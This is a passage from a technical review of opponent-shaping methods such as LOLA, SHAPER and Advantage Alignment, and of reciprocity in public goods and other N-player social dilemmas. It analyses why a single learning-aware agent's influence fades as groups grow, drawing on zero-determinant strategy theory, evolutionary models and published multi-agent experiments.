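The condition on S includes only the next round, but reciprocators also respond to each other. If all of player j's co-players contribute in proportion to what the others did in the previous round, one extra contribution by j raises their total by 1 in the next round, by slightly less in the round after that, and so on. With f = 4/3 and γ = 0.96, these increases together make contributing worthwhile only in groups of up to ten players. A whole group of reciprocators can therefore sustain cooperation that a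 lone reciprocator could not, but agents with nearly random policies do not start in such a group.

### Threshold rules

A reciprocator can respond more sharply by contributing only if the number of others who contributed reaches a threshold. A co-player's choice then affects the reciprocator only when it determines whether the threshold is reached. If everyone else contributes half the time, the best threshold gives an average response to each co-player of 0.50 in a group of three, 0.38 in a group of five and 0.27 in a group of ten. These figures are all below 0.52, and no other rule based on the last round gives a higher average.

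When everyone already contributes, however, a player who requires all the others to contribute responds fully to each of them, because any single defection makes it withhold. A strict threshold can therefore protect existing cooperation much better than it can create cooperation among agents that have just started learning.

Evolutionary models have the same difficulty. The best-known treatment is Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1988 paper *The evolution of reciprocity in sizeable groups*, which studied players who help if at least x others helped in the previous round. Powers and Lehmann explain that when groups form at random, the only evolutionarily stable version of this rule requires help from all the others. It can spread among players who never help only if at least one group consists entirely of players who follow it. If 10 per cent of the population follows the rule, a follower's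 chance of being in such a group is 1 in 10 when the group size N is 2, 1 in 10,000 when N is 5 and 1 in a billion when N is 10.

This pessimistic result is partly due to thresholds. In an abstract for a talk on the 1988 paper, Takezawa calls its argument premature and reports that the results change significantly if players adjust how much they contribute in response to the group's average, instead of switching between full cooperation and none. Takezawa and Price (2010) later published an analysis of this continuous form of reciprocity.

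Strict thresholds are also fragile. If three or more players all require full cooperation and one withholds by mistake, the others withhold in the next round and nobody has a reason to resume cooperating. With ten players who each make a mistake 1 per cent of the time, almost one round in ten contains a mistake.

A rule called win-stay, lose-shift recovers more easily. In its group version, each player contributes if all players made the same choice in the last round, and otherwise withholds. After one mistake, everyone withholds for a round and then contributes again. *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas* studies this type of rule. According to *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* (Hilbe, Wu and colleagues, 2015), a group that follows it is in equilibrium if f is at least 2N/(N + 1), when players value all rounds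 equally. This threshold is 1.50 for three players and 1.82 for ten, and f = 2 is enough for a group of any size. The drawback is that whenever one player defects, everyone forgoes the benefits of cooperation for a round.

Longer punishments do not remove the need for several reciprocators. However long its memory, one reciprocator can withhold only one contribution per round, worth f/N to player j. Player j saves 1 − f/N per round by never contributing. With f = 4/3, this saving exceeds the loss in any group of three or more, so player j still does better by never contributing than by always contributing if there is only one reciprocator. Longer memory may still help in groups with more reciprocators, as the title of *Small groups and long memories promote cooperation* suggests for evolving populations.

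### Responses aimed at individuals

If players can respond to individuals separately, the problem becomes much easier. Suppose player j loses P in the next round whenever it fails to contribute. Contributing is then worthwhile if γP is at least 1 − f/N. With γ = 0.96, a penalty of 1.04 is enough for a group of any size, although the required S would rise without limit as the group grew if f stayed fixed.

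One way to target a free rider is to add games between pairs. In *Think global, act local*, Hauser, Hendriks and colleagues (2016) had groups of people, averaging 39 members, play a public goods game. After each round, every participant played a prisoner's dilemma with two neighbours. Participants cooperated less with neighbours who had contributed little to the group, and low contributors gave more after both neighbours had defected against them. The experiment shows that reciprocity can work in a large group if people can direct it at particular members. The added games allow this because they give each participant an action that affects only one co-player, which the public goods game lacks.

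Groups can also expel defectors. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989), in *Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism*, show that this can support cooperation even when the number of rounds is known in advance. But the threat of expulsion is less credible if the remaining members prefer a large group, because expelling someone hurts them too. The threat can also enforce outcomes that are bad for the group.

Punishment creates a second free-rider problem, because a player who contributes but leaves punishment to others does better than one who does both. Punishment can also weaken as the number of free riders grows. Powers and Lehmann criticise models in which each free rider loses the full value of a shared punishment fund, and argue that the free riders should split the penalty. In a group of ten with f = 4/3, each free rider's penalty has to be about 0.90 to deter free riding. A fund of 3 units would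 therefore deter three free riders, who would lose 1 unit each, but not nine, who would each lose a third of a unit.

An opponent-shaping agent would also have to learn that it gains more from punishing than it loses. If punishment turns a free rider into a permanent contributor, the punisher gains f/N in every later round. With f = 4/3 and γ = 0.96, the total discounted gain is 16 in a group of two but 3.2 in a group of ten. Everyone else gains the same amount without losing anything.

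### How LOLA's correction changes with group size

LOLA's shaping correction for player i is a sum of products, one for each co-player j. The same payoffs give a rough estimate of the correction's size at the start of learning, before any player's behaviour depends on what the others did.

One factor in the product is f/N, the amount player i gains if j contributes more often. The other is the change in j's incentive to contribute when player i's policy changes. If player i becomes fully responsive to j, this change is γf/N, because player i's extra contribution reaches j one round later. Each product is therefore at most γ(f/N)². There are N − 1 of these products, so with f fixed, their sum falls roughly as 1/N in large groups.

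This estimate is generous, because it assumes that player i can respond fully to every co-player at once. If the player instead responds in proportion to the share of contributors, each product is divided by N − 1 and the total falls to γ(f/N)². The table shows both cases for f = 4/3 and γ = 0.96. The last column gives the look-ahead rate η at which the shaping term for proportional reciprocity equals the cost of contributing more, assuming everyone else contributes half the time.

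| Players | Correction with full response to each co-player | Correction with proportional response | Look-ahead rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.43η | 0.43η | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.38η | 0.19η | 1.4 |
| 5 | 0.27η | 0.07η | 5.2 |
| 10 | 0.15η | 0.02η | 24 |

The two-player threshold rate of 0.38 is equivalent to the 0.125 calculated earlier for LOLA, because payoffs in the contribution game are a third as large as in the prisoner's dilemma.

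Raising the look-ahead rate is not a practical solution for large groups. With ten players and a rate of 24, LOLA would predict that a co-player's probability of contributing falls by about 21 in one step. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so the linear approximation behind the method no longer makes sense. Encoding policies as log-odds would avoid impossible probabilities, but the linear prediction could still be badly wrong.

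If f/N stays at 2/3, neither the 0.43η correction for proportional reciprocity nor the cost of contributing changes. A look-ahead rate that works for two players would also start to build reciprocity in a larger group. A lone LOLA agent would still give naive co-players too little incentive, but if all N agents learned to respond in proportion, each would face a total response of 1, more than the required 0.52. Holding f/N fixed therefore changes the problem from weak incentives to getting enough agents to reciprocate at the same time.

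### What one player can still enforce

The extortion strategies that Press and Dyson described belong to a wider class called zero-determinant strategies. A player using one forces a fixed linear relation between its own long-run payoff and the payoffs of the others, whatever they do. Pan, Hao and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game*, showed that a single player can also do this in the contribution game. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-determinant alliances in multiplayer social dilemmas*, extended the theory to every symmetric social dilemma, with any number of players. The relation is

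average payoff of the others = s × own payoff + (1 − s) × l

The baseline l is what everyone earns if all players use the same strategy. The slope s determines how closely the others' payoffs follow the player's own. Four kinds of strategy have received most attention:

| Strategy | Parameters in the contribution game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | s = 1 | The others earn the same on average as the player |
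| Extortionate | l = 0, s between 0 and 1 | The others earn a fraction s of what the player earns |
| Generous | l = f − 1, s between 0 and 1 | The others earn at least as much as the player |
| Equaliser | s = 0 | The others earn l on average |

The proportional rule used above, under which a player contributes with a probability equal to the share of the other players who contributed, is a fair strategy for any group size. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues call it proportional tit-for-tat and suggest that it may be a more natural group version of tit-for-tat than a threshold rule.

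A player can enforce equal payoffs without producing cooperation. If everybody defects, everyone earns zero, so payoffs are still equal. In a group of three with f = 2 and γ = 0.96, a lone proportional player earns about as much as its co-players, but both of them still gain by contributing less. The proportional player's strategy limits how much they can profit at its expense, but does not prevent them from settling on a poor outcome together.

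Other kinds of control weaken as the group grows. A lone player can fix the others' average payoff only if N is at most 2f/(f − 1), which allows up to four players when f = 2. With the same f, an extortioner can earn at most 4 times the others' average in a group of three, 2.67 times in a group of five and 2.25 times in a group of ten.

That maximum equals the advantage of a player who always defects, according to the slopes listed by Hilbe, Wu and colleagues. An extortioner in a two-player game can demand a large share while still rewarding cooperation, but the harshest possible extortioner in a large group never contributes and so gives nobody a reason to cooperate.

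These formulas assume an endless game in which all rounds count equally. Govaert and Cao (2019), in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, derive the discount factors above which a player can enforce a given relation when the game may end after any round. A discount factor of γ = 0.96, for example, gives an expected length of 25 rounds. The first move also matters in such games, because the player has less time to offset its effect.

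### Alliances

Players can regain some of this control by acting together. If k players agree on the same zero-determinant strategy, Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues show that they enforce the same type of relation between their average payoff and that of the outsiders. The slope changes to

(s(N − 1) − (k − 1))/(N − k)

In a group of ten, one extortioner with s = 0.8 leaves the others with 80 per cent of its payoff on average. If four allies use the same strategy, the outsiders get 70 per cent of the allies' payoff.

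An alliance can extort without limit if it makes up at least (f − 1)/f of the group, which is half when f = 2 and a quarter when f = 4/3. Controlling the outsiders' average payoff takes fewer members. In a group of ten with f = 2, four are enough. The required share levels off in large groups, but the number of allies needed keeps growing with group size.

Larger alliances also have more to gain from being generous. In simulations with seven players, f = 3 and randomly chosen outsiders, extortionate alliances had the largest advantage over the outsiders, while sufficiently large generous alliances earned the most in absolute terms. Extortionate and fair allies retaliate when outsiders exploit them, but this also hurts their fellow allies. Hilbe, Traulsen and colleagues prove that once a generous alliance reaches a critical size, outsiders do best by being generous too.

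The theory assumes the alliance already exists and does not explain how one would form. Agents trained separately would have to learn compatible strategies, and each would have an incentive to leave reciprocation to the others.

### Generosity and extortion under evolution

Hilbe, Wu and colleagues tested which strategies survive in a simulated population of 100 players, who formed random groups and tended to copy those who earned more. Players could always defect, always contribute, use proportional tit-for-tat, or use an extortionate or generous strategy with s = 0.8. With f = 2, generous players were the most common type only in groups of fewer than six. In groups of eight, defectors and extortioners took over. The extortioners' success did not mean high payoffs, because a group made up entirely of extortioners earns zero.

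In small groups, extortion could help cooperation start. Extortioners and proportional players do no worse than defectors and so can spread among them by chance. Once they are common enough, generous players can take over. This resembles the path from extortion to mutual cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues found in two-player learning.

Larger groups interrupt this path because generosity becomes easier to exploit. A defector in a group of generous players earns more than it would by cooperating unless

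s > 1 − 1/(N − 1)

The slope s has to be above 0.50 in a group of three, 0.75 in a group of five and 0.89 in a group of ten. At s = 1 the strategy is proportional tit-for-tat, which is fair but recovers poorly from mistakes. Lowering the slope makes the strategy more generous and forgiving, but larger groups leave less room to do this because the minimum slope is higher.

The condition does not contain f, so raising f in proportion to N does not relax it. Chen, Wu and Wang (2021), in *Evolutionary dynamics of zero-determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer games*, derived the same threshold in different notation and held f/N at 0.75. As groups grew, fewer starting strategies led to generosity and more led to extortion. In one test, generous players competed only against players who always defect. The generous players could dominate in groups of two, three and five if the population was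 large enough, but in groups of ten they died out at every population size tested, from 10 to 1,000.

Larger populations and larger groups thus had opposite effects. The distinction matters for claims that cooperation "scales", because many agents playing in small groups face a different problem from many agents sharing one pool.

Zero-determinant strategies are only a small part of the strategies players can use, so Hilbe, Wu and colleagues also let mutants use any memory-one strategy, with f = 2.4. Average payoffs were close to the maximum of 1.4 in small groups and fell in larger ones. The population spent more than 20 per cent of the time near win-stay, lose-shift in groups of fewer than five, but 12 per cent in groups of seven. Hilbe, Wu and colleagues note that earlier work found that this strategy remains successful if f/N stays constant. The effect of group size therefore depends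 on the available strategies as well as on the payoffs.

Their last experiment comes closest to opponent shaping. One player kept a fixed strategy while the others tried alternatives one at a time and tended to adopt those with higher payoffs. In small groups, the others usually became cooperative if the fixed player was extortionate, generous or proportional. In groups of eight, their choices hardly depended on which of these strategies the fixed player used. The main exception was a player who always contributed, whose co-players mostly learned to defect.

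### Agents that value the future

In evolutionary models, strategies usually spread by copying, whereas reinforcement learners improve their own rewards. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which cooperation is stable for two common kinds of reinforcement learning. The cooperative action must bring a higher discounted return than the alternative in every situation an agent can observe, given what the others do.

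They applied it to a public goods game in which the environment can be productive or degraded. The factor that multiplies contributions is r_A in the productive state and r_B in the degraded state. If all k players contribute, the productive state continues. Otherwise, the chance of degradation equals the share of players who defect. The environment recovers only after everyone contributes. Contributing in both states is stable if

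k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B)

provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. To see where the bound comes from, suppose the environment is productive and everyone else contributes. Defecting saves a player 1 − r_A/k but brings a 1/k chance of degradation, which would lower its next payoff by r_A − r_B. Contributing is better if γ(r_A − r_B)/k exceeds 1 − r_A/k, which gives the formula.

With the values r_A = 2.8 and r_B = 1.2 that Geng and colleagues used, and γ = 0.999, the bound is 4.4, so cooperation is stable in groups of up to four. More patient agents could not sustain it in groups of five, because the bound would still be 4.4 if γ were 1. In their simulations, too, cooperation became less common as groups grew.

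The agents in this game respond to the environment and not to each other, so the result does not directly concern reciprocity, but it has the same structure as the condition on S. Each player has only a 1/k influence on what happens next, and valuing the future cannot make up for this if the group is too large. Stability also does not guarantee successful learning, since always defecting can be stable in the same game.

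### Unequal learning rates

Naive learners may sometimes cooperate without shaping. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 agents that played a prisoner's dilemma with every member of the population. Each agent had one probability of cooperating after its partner cooperated and another after its partner defected. It adjusted both probabilities by gradient ascent on its average payoff. When all agents learned at the same rate, they ended up always defecting. When their learning rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, they learned generous tit-for-tat, which cooperates after cooperation and forgives some defections.

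The difference arose early in training, when all agents became less forgiving and less willing to return cooperation. Slow learners that had started out highly reciprocal kept much of that reciprocity, while faster learners moved towards defection. Once no agents were forgiving, the remaining reciprocators made cooperation advantageous, and the others began to move back towards it. After this stage, equal learning rates were enough as long as they were low. Introducing unequal rates only then did not restore cooperation in a population that had learned at equal rates, because it had already lost its reciprocators.

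Small random changes to the updates also led a population with equal learning rates to cooperate, although two noisy learners alone still ended in mutual defection. Over a wide range of settings, only some runs with populations of ten ended in cooperation, while runs with populations of 1,000 nearly always had the same outcome when the settings were the same. An experiment that compares groups that include shapers with groups of naive learners should therefore give both the same spread of learning rates.

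This success does not show that reciprocity works in large groups, because every interaction in the simulation had two players and an agent could respond to each partner separately. Cooperation was beneficial against a partner whose response was above 0.5, whatever the size of the population. In a contribution game with 2,500 players, each player would have only one action with which to respond to all 2,499 others.

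### Incentives along the path of learning

Most of these results compare payoffs for fixed strategies or describe evolution, but a shaper can also take advantage of its co-players' ongoing learning. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the DUOS agent got a naive learner to cooperate by changing its own policy over time, so an analysis of its final policy alone would have missed most of the effect.

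This weakens the argument from incentives but does not refute it. A naive learner that follows exact gradients contributes more after an update only if contributing increases its return at that moment. A shaper therefore has to create this incentive first, though it can withdraw it once its co-player contributes. In a group where S is too small, a single shaper may not be able to create the incentive alone. Learners that estimate gradients from limited play can move in the wrong direction, which gives a shaper more opportunities but makes the result less predictable.

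A shaper can also exploit gradient learners because they consider only small changes in behaviour. Suppose a shaper in the three-player game with f = 4/3 contributes only if neither of its two naive co-players has defected in the last three rounds. Each co-player would do better by never contributing than by always contributing. But if both already contribute more than about 85 per cent of the time, a co-player loses more than it gains from one more defection, so both learn to contribute even more. With nine naive co-players, the same strategy works only if they already contribute about 99.6 per cent of the time, even when the shaper chooses the best length of punishment, around 20 rounds.

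The co-players' initial chances of contributing can also decide the outcome when the shaper uses a simple rule. In the earlier three-player example for POLA, the two naive co-players start with different chances of contributing, and both eventually learn to contribute. If both started at 50 per cent, they would learn to free ride, because each would face a response of 0.50, below the required 0.52.

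A shaper in a large group still has an incentive to get its co-players to contribute. If all of them change from free riding to contributing, it gains f(N − 1)/N per round, which with f = 4/3 is 0.67 in a group of two and 1.2 in a group of ten. But it has too little influence to bring this about alone. Several shapers could combine their influence, but each would bear the loss from its own reciprocity while sharing the benefit with the whole group.

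## Experiments with three to five players in matrix games

The most direct test of opponent shaping in groups is *Leading the Pack*, which Souly and colleagues presented at a 2023 workshop on multi-agent security. They ran LOLA and SHAPER in four games, each with three, four and five players. Shaping often led to higher global welfare than naive learning, but the advantage faded as groups grew. Adding players also changed the games in other ways, so group size is only one possible cause of the decline.

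### The four games

In all four games, each player either cooperates or defects in every round.

| Game | Payoffs | Cooperators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives every other player 2 | No minimum |
| Snowdrift | If anyone clears the road, everyone benefits, and those who shovel split a fixed cost | 1 |
| Tragedy of the commons | Cooperating costs 3, and everyone gets 5 if enough players cooperate | 2 of 3, 3 of 4, 3 of 5 |
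| Stag hunt | Cooperating costs 3, and if enough players cooperate, everyone gets 6 times the share who did | 2 of 3, 2 or 3 of 4, 3 of 5 |

This prisoner's dilemma is equivalent to the contribution game with f/N fixed at 2/3. A cooperator gives each co-player as much in a group of five as in a pair, so the game leaves out one of the main theoretical reasons why cooperation would fail in larger groups.

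In the commons game, global welfare is highest when exactly the required number of players cooperate, because each extra cooperator loses 3 and adds no benefit. The best outcome for the group therefore has one free rider in games of three or four players and two in games of five. In Snowdrift, the total payoff lost to shovelling is the same however many players share it, so global welfare is highest whenever at least one player shovels. The paper does not list the payoffs for Snowdrift.

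The paper gives two different rules for the four-player stag hunt. In the text, a successful hunt needs more than half the players, which means three, but under the payoff formula in the appendix, two are enough. With two hunters, each receives 6 × 2/4 = 3 and loses 3 for hunting, so the second hunter gains nothing by joining. Any further hunter loses 1.5. Hunting stag therefore never raises a player's immediate payoff under the formula, and the game is close to a prisoner's dilemma. Under the rule in the text, the third hunter gains 1.5.

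### How the agents learned

The naive learners were recurrent networks that updated with PPO after every episode of 100 rounds. The LOLA agents used DiCE to estimate their co-players' next learning steps from play. SHAPER, which again trained with evolution strategies, kept the same parameters for a whole trial of 1,000 episodes.

Souly and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They list their settings for SHAPER and the naive learners but not for LOLA, whose results in two-player games depend heavily on the look-ahead rate. A poor result for LOLA could therefore come from its settings as well as from group size. The study has no two-player condition to test whether its LOLA agents reproduce the known two-player results.

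### One shaper among naive learners

In the first set of experiments, one LOLA or SHAPER agent played with naive learners it had not encountered in training. The paper presents the scores in charts rather than tables, so its findings mainly concern which method did better and whether results rose or fell.

SHAPER led to higher global welfare than LOLA in most games. In every three-player game, SHAPER also exploited its co-players, earning more than they did. Its success varied in larger groups, and it had the most difficulty in the stag hunt and the commons game. When SHAPER could not exploit its co-players, it sometimes settled for a lower reward but avoided the worst outcome for the group.

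The paper's summaries of these results conflict. According to the introduction, shaping "consistently" raised welfare above the baseline, but according to the caption of the main chart, neither method improved on naive learning as the number of players increased. The abstract credits the improvement to "model-based" methods, which would mean LOLA, while the introduction and results section favour SHAPER, which is model-free. The abstract's wording is probably a mistake, since the methods section also mislabels LOLA as model-free at one point.

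Higher welfare doesn't show that the agents learned to reciprocate. Suppose a shaper in the prisoner's dilemma always defects and has somehow led all its naive co-players to cooperate. The payoffs, counted from zero for mutual defection, are then:

| Players | Shaper | Each naive learner | Each player if all cooperated | Share of the highest possible welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
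| 3 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 75% |
| 5 | 8 | 5 | 7 | 80% |

A player exploited by a lone opponent does worse than under mutual defection, but when a shaper exploits two or more co-players, they also benefit from each other's cooperation and do better than under mutual defection. A selfish shaper can therefore improve its co-players' rewards, as Souly and colleagues report, while free riding on them completely. Souly and colleagues did not test their agents against a program that always defects, which Zhao and colleagues had done to identify reciprocity.

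The table also helps explain why SHAPER's advantage faded. If SHAPER had exploited its co-players equally well in every group, welfare in the prisoner's dilemma would have risen from 67 to 80 per cent of the maximum as groups grew from three to five players, so exploitation alone cannot explain a decline in welfare. More likely, SHAPER became less able to get its co-players to cooperate, though its advantage could also have shrunk because naive learners did better without it.

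Each group in these experiments had only one shaper, so conflict between shapers cannot be the cause. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a single learning-aware agent among naive learners faces an ordinary single-agent problem, in which the others' learning is part of the environment. Either the shaper had too little influence, or evolution strategies failed to find the best way to use that influence.

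### Several shapers in one group

Souly and colleagues then increased the number of SHAPER agents. They trained them in fixed teams:

1. Create a population of teams, each with the same number of shapers.
2. Let every team play a full trial with copies of the same naive learners.
3. Base the next generation on the most successful teams.

Shapers never played with members of other teams, so a whole team evolved together.

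In the prisoner's dilemma, welfare was highest when about a third of the players were shapers. This figure is rough because such small groups allow only a few proportions. One shaper makes up 33, 25 or 20 per cent of a group of three, four or five, and two make up 67, 50 or 40 per cent. Welfare fell when most players were shapers, which Souly and colleagues attribute to excessive exploitation of the remaining naive learners.

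The payoffs suggest that this exploitation also hurt the shapers. If two shapers in a group of three defect while the naive learner cooperates, each shaper gets 2 and the learner gets −1. If all three cooperated, each would get 3. In larger groups too, two or more shapers who all defect earn less than they would if everyone cooperated, while a lone shaper who exploits everyone earns 1 point more.

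Team selection should have helped the shapers discover this. As written, the training algorithm adds rewards to a single total for the trial and uses that total to update every shaper. If the total covers the whole team, then in a team of two, each shaper that cooperates takes 1 from the team's reward and adds 2, whatever the naive learners do. The two shapers would then have a reason to cooperate with each other even without influencing anyone's learning. Welfare still fell, which suggests that either the total does not combine the shapers' rewards or training did not find the team's best policy.

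More shapers did raise welfare in Snowdrift. According to Souly and colleagues, extra shapers make it easier to coordinate on which naive learner has to shovel. If all the shapers refuse and there is only one naive learner, it does best by clearing the road alone, because a blocked road is worse for it than doing all the shoveling. This outcome requires the shapers to commit to refusing, but it doesn't require reciprocity.

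Training the shapers together may have been important for this success. In Chicken, the two-player game closest to Snowdrift, each player wants the other to give way. Lee and colleagues ran tournaments in which SHAPER, trained only against naive learners, had the lowest self-play score in Chicken of the seven methods tested. They suggest that such training mainly teaches an agent to exploit. The Snowdrift result therefore may not hold for shapers that different developers have trained separately.

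Additional shapers did not generally help in the commons game or the stag hunt. Two shapers succeeded in the three-player version, with one cooperating and the other defecting. Coordination failed with more players or more shapers.

### Why the majority games are difficult

In the commons game, cooperating benefits a player in the current round only if it brings the number of cooperators up to the minimum. The player then gets 5 − 3 = 2 instead of 0. In every other case, cooperating leaves the player 3 worse off. A player therefore gains on average from cooperating only if the chance of being the decisive cooperator is above 60 per cent.

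The successful pair of shapers in the three-player game created this situation by having one shaper cooperate and the other defect. The naive learner was then always decisive, so it earned 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. The three-player stag hunt works the same way, except that the decisive hunter gains 1.

A lone shaper has less control because it cannot choose what the other learners do. Suppose it either always cooperates or always defects, and the naive learners all cooperate with the same probability. The table shows when a naive learner in the commons game would gain by cooperating more. These figures follow from the payoffs and do not appear in the paper.

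| Players | If the shaper always cooperates | If the shaper always defects |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | When the other learner cooperates less than 40% of the time | When the other learner cooperates more than 60% of the time |
| 4 | Never | When the other learners each cooperate more than 77% of the time |
| 5 | Never | Never |

In a group of three, a shaper that always cooperates can get cooperation started. If the two learners begin by cooperating 50 per cent of the time, both become less cooperative until they approach 40 per cent. Small differences between them then grow, and one ends up cooperating while the other free rides. The shaper and the cooperating learner each get a payoff of 2, and the free rider gets 5.

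Neither simple policy works from a random start in groups of four or five. The shaper would have to treat similar learners differently or respond to earlier rounds in a way that makes cooperation more rewarding later. SHAPER has the memory to learn such a policy, but finding one by trial and error would be much harder.

The teams of shapers that failed had enough influence to succeed, however. In the four-player commons game, if two shapers always cooperated, the two naive learners would need only one cooperator between them, as in the three-player case above. With five players, three learners would need to supply that last cooperator. Each would gain by cooperating as long as the other two each did so less than about 23 per cent of the time, and one of the three would again end up cooperating. The shapers would earn 2 each instead of the 0 that everyone gets when all defect. Team selection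 favoured shapers that found this solution, so it is more likely that they failed to find it or to coordinate on it.

### Group size was not the only change

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the commons game does not become steadily harder with more players. It requires three cooperators whether there are four players or five. If everyone acts at random, enough players cooperate 31 per cent of the time in the four-player game and 50 per cent of the time in the five-player game. A learner exploring at random is therefore more likely to discover the benefits of cooperation in the larger group.

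The immediate incentive to cooperate changes differently. The next table compares both measures when all players cooperate half the time. The losses are calculated from the published payoffs. The four-player stag hunt has two percentages, one for a minimum of two hunters and one for a minimum of three.

| | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: average loss from cooperating | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
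| Commons: chance that enough players cooperate | 50% | 31% | 50% |
| Commons: average loss from cooperating | 0.50 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Stag hunt: chance that enough players cooperate | 50% | 69% or 31% | 50% |
| Stag hunt: average loss from cooperating | 0.50 | 1.13 | 1.28 |

In both majority games, cooperating reduces a player's payoff by more than twice as much on average in a group of four as in a group of three. Naive learners in the larger groups therefore start with a stronger push towards defection, which a shaper has to overcome. Some of the difference between the three-player and four-player results could come from this change in payoffs rather than from a general weakness of shaping in groups.

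The prisoner's dilemma is the fairest comparison across group sizes because the payoff a player gives up by cooperating and the payoff each co-player gains stay the same. A naive learner therefore needs the same total response from the others to benefit from cooperating at every group size, 0.52 with a discount factor of 0.96. A lone shaper that responds in proportion to the number of cooperators supplies 0.50, 0.33 and 0.25 in groups of three, four and five. The best threshold rule supplies 0.50, 0.50 and 0.38 when everyone else cooperates half the time.

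A lone shaper thus falls just short in a group of three and further short in a group of five. SHAPER has a memory of more than one round and changes its behaviour as its co-players learn, so it may be able to make up a small shortfall more easily than a large one. This would explain its success with three players and a weaker effect with five. If so, four players should be only slightly harder than three, but the paper describes only a general decline.

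The shortfall matters mainly at the start, because a strict threshold can protect existing cooperation in any of these groups. Of the causes identified by theory, the difficulty of responding to several learners through one action, especially early in training, therefore fits the prisoner's dilemma results best. The payoffs rule out a falling return from each contribution as an explanation.

Souly and colleagues did not run POLA or test groups of more than five players. The advantage of opponent shaping shrank as groups grew, which led them to suggest that it may not perform well with many players, but three group sizes are too few to show whether the advantage would level off or disappear.

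### Other experiments that vary the number of players

An earlier shaping experiment had more than two players, although Souly and colleagues describe previous work as limited to pairs. *A Policy Gradient Algorithm for Learning to Learn in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced Meta-MAPG. Its update has three parts: the ordinary policy gradient, a term for the agent's own future learning, and a term for its effect on the other agents' learning, which corresponds to LOLA's shaping term.

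In two-player rock-paper-scissors, a Meta-MAPG agent learned to lose slightly during the first two batches of games, then to win much more as its co-player adapted. Kim and colleagues repeated the experiment with three and four players, using 10 random seeds. They compared Meta-MAPG with Meta-PG, a similar method that does not account for the agent's effect on the others' learning. Meta-MAPG agents received higher rewards than Meta-PG agents at every group size, but rewards fell for both as players were added.

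Kim and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. The number of possible outcomes of a round grows exponentially, from 9 with two players to 27 with three and 81 with four, and the agent has more learners to influence. They also observed that the co-players shifted more quickly towards choosing all three moves equally often, which left the agent less to exploit. These results support the idea that a single shaper's advantage shrinks in larger groups. They are not evidence about cooperation, because rock-paper-scissors is fully competitive.

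As of December 2026, no later study appears to have varied the number of players in a social dilemma among opponent-shaping agents while keeping the payoffs comparable. Lee and colleagues used only pairs in their tournaments and propose larger social dilemmas as future work. Sane and colleagues tested groups of four to six, but used a different game for each size, and they still describe opponent-shaping methods as typically restricted to two players. *Intelligent Interaction at Scale*, the doctoral thesis of Willi (2026), who co-wrote *Leading the Pack*, has chapters on COLA and SHAPER but none on the N-player experiments.

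The closest controlled comparison, by Wolfe and Plotkin, used naive learners. With 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, they found that populations with more varied learning rates could sustain cooperation at a lower ratio of benefit to cost. But the agents always played in pairs, so the experiments varied the size of the population and not the number of players in each game.

Experiments with people have covered a wider range of group sizes. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) studied the prisoner's dilemma in groups of up to nine. They note that most earlier work on group size used games with a fixed number of rounds.

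A similar test of opponent shaping could build on Souly and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma. Adding a two-player condition and groups of about ten would show how quickly the shaper's advantage fades when the payoffs between each pair of players stay the same. Repeating the experiment with f fixed would measure the additional effect of a falling return from each contribution. The test would also need teams of separately trained shapers, because agents that evolved together may have learned to coordinate only with each other.

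## Experiments in larger simulated environments

In the matrix games, LOLA and SHAPER helped less as groups grew from three players to five. Advantage Alignment has the strongest results in larger groups. Its developers have tested it on seven agents harvesting apples and on up to ten companies and investors facing climate risk. Its agents did better than ordinary learners in both settings, but reciprocity may not explain the improvement.

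### Seven agents and six apple bushes

Duque and colleagues used Commons Harvest Open, a game from the Melting Pot collection of multi-agent test environments. Seven agents move around a map with six apple bushes and earn 1 point for every apple they eat. Apples grow back more often when other apples are nearby, and never grow back where none are left. The group does best if some apples stay on every bush, but an agent that eats fewer apples may only leave more for the others. Each agent sees only an image of its immediate surroundings and can zap rivals to keep them away.

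Each training game matched five copies of the current agent with two earlier versions of it. In the test games, two exploiters that the agents had not met in training replaced the earlier versions. The score is the average reward of the five copies, scaled so that random play scores 0 and a reference agent trained for a billion steps scores 1.

| Training method | First test scenario | Second test scenario | Average |
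|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment | 1.78 | 1.48 | 1.63 |
| PPO, own reward | 1.15 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| PPO, sum of all rewards | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.39 |

Five other methods, which Melting Pot supplies as baselines, averaged between 0.52 and 0.94. Images from the games also show Advantage Alignment agents keeping more bushes alive for longer than either kind of PPO agent. Duque and colleagues conclude that their method scales to games with many players, incomplete information and image inputs.

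The Advantage Alignment score comes from the best of ten training runs, as the rules of the Melting Pot contest allow, so it shows what the method can achieve rather than what it usually achieves. The score also leaves out the exploiters' rewards. Five agents that kept the exploiters away from the apples would score well even if all seven agents together ate no more than before. The low score for summed rewards is also hard to interpret, because agents that value everyone's reward may share well with each other and still lose to exploiters.

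### Guarding a bush

What the agents learned depended on β, the weight of the shaping term. With β = 0.5, agents in most runs learned to eat apples as fast as they could. With β = 1, agents guarded bushes, eating the apples in moderation and zapping any other agent that came to their bush. With β = 2, agents in most runs moved along fixed routes and ate only some of the apples on each bush.

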